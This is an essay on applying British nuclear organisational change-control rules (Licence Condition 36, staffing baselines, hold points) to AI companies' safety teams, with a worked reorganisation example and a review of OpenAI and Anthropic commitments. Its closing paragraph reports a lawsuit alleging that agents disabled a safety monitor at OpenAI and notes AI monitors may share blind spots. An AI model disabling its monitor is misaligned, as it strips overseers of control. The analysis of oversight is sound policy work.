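A company can meet its staffing minimums and limits on working hours and still remove the only person who understands a danger. Organisational change control is meant to prevent this by requiring a safety assessment before posts are cut, merged or moved. Every nuclear site licence in Great Britain includes Licence Condition 36, reproduced in ONR's inspector guide *LC 36*, which requires the licence holder to keep enough money and staff for safe operation and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.

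The process starts with the nuclear baseline, a current record of the posts and skills that the organisation needs for safety. The company has to justify its size and structure, not just list its current staff. Inspectors also check whether the people in those posts can realistically do the work. They treat persistent shortages, or unqualified people staying in a post for a long time, as signs that the company may be unable or unwilling to pay for safety.

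The company then grades each proposed change by the harm it could cause if nothing were done to reduce the risk. More serious changes need more analysis, more challenge from others and a written justification, which in some cases goes to ONR. Managers have to plan safeguards for the transition, monitor it and review the result. The process also covers changes to the board, because losing a knowledgeable director can affect safety.

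ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large change into small proposals that each look harmless. Managers must consider the combined effect of changes that happen at the same time. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI replaced its head of safety, reorganised its work on catastrophic risks and moved engineers to security within about two months. An assessor who followed ONR's guidance would have considered these changes together.

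ONR can require a company to submit parts of its procedure for approval, and the company may not alter those parts without permission. It can also order the company to halt a change and not resume it without ONR's consent. No regulator appears to have this power over the organisation of an AI company.

The condition allows rapid growth. ONR expects the staffing baseline for a site under construction to change with the project. The baseline may include hold points, which are stages the company cannot pass until it has the staff it needs. An AI company could similarly wait to start training a more capable model until, say, ten responders had passed an assessment on incidents from the previous model.

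Evidence that change control prevents accidents is mostly indirect. Esso moved its engineers away from Longford without assessing the change, which is the kind of decision change control is supposed to catch. The Safety Directors Forum's Organisational Capability Working Group considers a lack of organisational capability a common theme in major accidents, including Bhopal and Fukushima. But these cases were chosen because they ended badly, and nobody has compared the accident rates of similar companies with and without change control.

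### Worked example: splitting a catastrophic-risk team

A hypothetical AI company has a central catastrophic-risk team of 14. Four members work on biology, five on cybersecurity and three on AI that can improve itself. The other two are the head and the deputy. The company plans to move each group into the research department for its subject. The head will take another job and the deputy will join the cybersecurity group. Nobody will be dismissed. The case resembles what the *Financial Times* reported about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded.

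Under the nuclear method, managers would have to grade this change by how much harm could follow if the new arrangement failed. The company might release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had recognised, so the change belongs in the highest grade, even though managers might consider it minor because staff numbers hardly change. A reviewer from outside the research departments should therefore examine the plan before anyone moves.

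**Which tasks lose an owner?** The assessor lists the team's work and writes the name of a future owner beside each task.

| Task | Owner now | Owner after the split | What the assessor would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and interpret tests in each subject | Subject groups | Subject groups | Nothing new |
| Keep danger thresholds comparable between subjects | Head | Nobody | A named owner with authority over all three groups |
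| Look for dangers outside the three subjects | Deputy | Nobody | Protected time for a named person |
| Write the combined report before a release | Deputy | Three group leaders jointly | One author who answers for the whole report |
| Object to a release that researchers want | Head | Group leaders, who now report to research managers | A route to the chief executive that avoids those managers |

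The tests remain, so a manager who checked only for them would not notice that the work of the two people without a subject of their own had stopped.

**Who covers absences?** Two of the biologists can judge whether a test of advice about pathogens was hard enough, and two members of the cybersecurity group have learned to do this by working beside them. If each person is away 15% of the time, independently of the others, all four are away 0.05% of the time, or about four hours a year. After the split, the cybersecurity staff gradually lose this skill, leaving only the two biologists, who are both away 2.25% of the time, or about eight days a year. More of those days will fall in August or late December than this calculation implies. The company could train two deputies in biology, or agree to postpone the relevant decisions when both biologists are away.

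If a company splits its testing team into separate groups, nobody may notice risks that arise from a combination of their findings. Suppose the biology group finds that a model can design a dangerous DNA sequence but considers the risk limited, because the firms that make DNA screen their orders. The cybersecurity group finds that the same model can break into the systems of medium-sized companies, which it rates as serious but below the critical level. Someone who read both reports might ask whether the model could help a customer disable the screening. The assessor would require each group to send its results, including those below the critical level, to one person with the time and knowledge to compare them. Before the split, the company could also plant a danger of this kind across two sets of test results and check whether staff working under the new arrangement find it.

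The company should decide in advance what would make it reverse the change, because managers will be tempted to explain away each failure afterwards. It might agree to restore the central team if the groups miss the planted danger, if a group leader's post stays empty for more than a month, or if a release goes ahead without a combined report. The company also has to keep reversal possible. If the former head has left and the deputy has lost touch with the other subjects, it cannot rebuild the team by redrawing the organisation chart. Running the old and new arrangements side by side for one major release would duplicate some work but let the company compare them before it loses anything.

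An assessor could still approve the split with these conditions. The procedure would have taken a few weeks and produced a document that an outsider could later compare with what happened.

### Proposals and promises at AI companies

David Robinson, who led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, resigned and, in an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, called for AI companies to adopt practices from older industries. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. People Matters quoted him as wanting AI laboratories to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to a disaster. He blamed the summer's incidents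 on how fast and flexibly people worked.

Robinson's experience makes his criticism hard to dismiss, and he conceded that his former colleagues were clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he argued for a change of culture deeper than "specific rules or new laws", and the press accounts of his essay give no minimum staffing level, limit on working hours or procedure for reorganisations. Redundant checks need such details, because a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers are exhausted or neither knows the subject.

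OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company was also tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI had by then paused training and shelved a release, which gives some support to the claim about slowing down. None of these measures addresses how many competent people are on duty or how long they work.

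Anthropic has gone further in giving its staff time. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei claimed in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. In his essay of 30 November, he announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. The wait is meant to let researchers study the model before it has a chance to improve itself, according to Omni's Swedish report *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* described the wait as an experiment and reported that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

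Two weeks is short for a thorough study, and half the time that the EU's code of practice treats as enough for most evaluations. But a fixed wait removes one source of pressure on reviewers, because colleagues cannot ask them to finish sooner.

Anthropic's other delay, of at least six weeks before it begins training its next model, works more like a hold point. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, WPXI reported. But the company will judge its own progress, and the reports give no staffing level or test result that would end the delay. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but the Associated Press report on WPXI described only a delay in training.

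Promises about resources are harder to verify. Press reports of Anthropic's latest transfer of staff to safety work do not give the size of the teams before the move or a minimum size for them afterwards. The company could move people back in spring without breaking any stated commitment.

OpenAI made a more precise promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), pledging that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported from unnamed sources that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. It had not published how much computing power this involved or a yearly schedule, so outsiders could not measure the shortfall.

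A company can also revise a promise before it has to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protection before reaching the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released a model under third-level protection in May 2025 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It had also published a marked-up copy in which a careful reader could have found the changes.

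| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Little, unless evaluators with staff-like access publish the dates | Whether anyone studied the model, and with what result |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Public statements to investors, which carry legal risk if they mislead | When training began and why |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff | Former employees' accounts | Who moved, what they can do and how long they stay |
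| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Nothing, without a published total | How much the team received |

Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees could move several items from the last column to the middle one, but METR would need to ask for rosters, hours and transfer records as well as data about models.

### Objections to organisational rules

Cost is the most common complaint about AI regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that the investor David Sacks had compared Amodei's proposals to the American state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Staffing rules would cost little compared with these companies' income. Filling six specialist posts around the clock would take about 30 people. At an assumed $2 million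 each, they would cost $60 million a year, or less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The larger expense is lost time, and Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day he announced his proposals, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one day's trading can have many causes.

Hour limits and change assessments could also slow the response to an emergency. The person sent home after 16 hours may understand the incident better than anyone else, and Anthropic might have lost weeks in April 2026 if it had needed a full assessment before moving 150 engineers to security and related work. Nuclear regulators allow exceptions in urgent cases. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* describes waivers that let a person exceed the limits under set conditions, and it advises sending that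 person home once a replacement has arrived and staffing is sufficient. Time spent handing over to the next shift need not count as work. An AI company could likewise move people immediately and complete the assessment within days, provided that the newcomers worked under supervision until then.

Competition is a more serious difficulty. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waits alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. A legal minimum for every developer in a country would remove that disadvantage among domestic companies, as the nuclear rules do for American plants, but would not bind companies abroad. This objection applies most strongly to long pauses. A company can hire deputies, limit shifts and assess reorganisations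 without stopping research, so these measures should come first if competition is the concern.

There may also be too few specialists to fill the posts. If only a handful of people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a strict minimum might lead companies to lower their standard until enough staff qualified. It is better to limit the work to what competent staff can cover. If each dangerous evaluation needs one qualified person on duty around the clock, and it takes five people to fill that post, a company with ten qualified people can supervise two evaluations at once and must postpone a third. Companies could also share an outside pool of specialists for rare subjects, much as the newer nuclear rule requires access to engineering advice without requiring an engineer in the control room. The companies would have to agree on how to protect their secrets, and a shared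 specialist would know each company's systems less well than an employee.

Finally, automated monitoring might make many human reviewers unnecessary, because it reads far more than people can and does not tire. Nuclear rules allow for this argument. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides newer plants into two classes, and plants that can control an accident without human action may use simpler staffing arrangements. But the applicant must show which safety functions are assigned to people, to automation and to the physical design, and the regulator must approve the staffing plan. Even plants that qualify for simpler staffing need operators who monitor the reactor continuously and can shut it down immediately.

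AI companies have a weaker case than reactor designers for removing people, because the reactors that need the least human help can rely partly on physical processes, such as cooling that works without pumps. An AI monitor is another trained model and may miss the same things as the model it monitors. Agents may also disable the monitor, as California's lawsuit alleges they did at OpenAI. A company that wants fewer reviewers could justify the reduction as a reactor designer does, by testing its monitoring software with realistic planted dangers, publishing how many the software catches and misses, and keeping enough competent people on duty to stop the work when the software fails.
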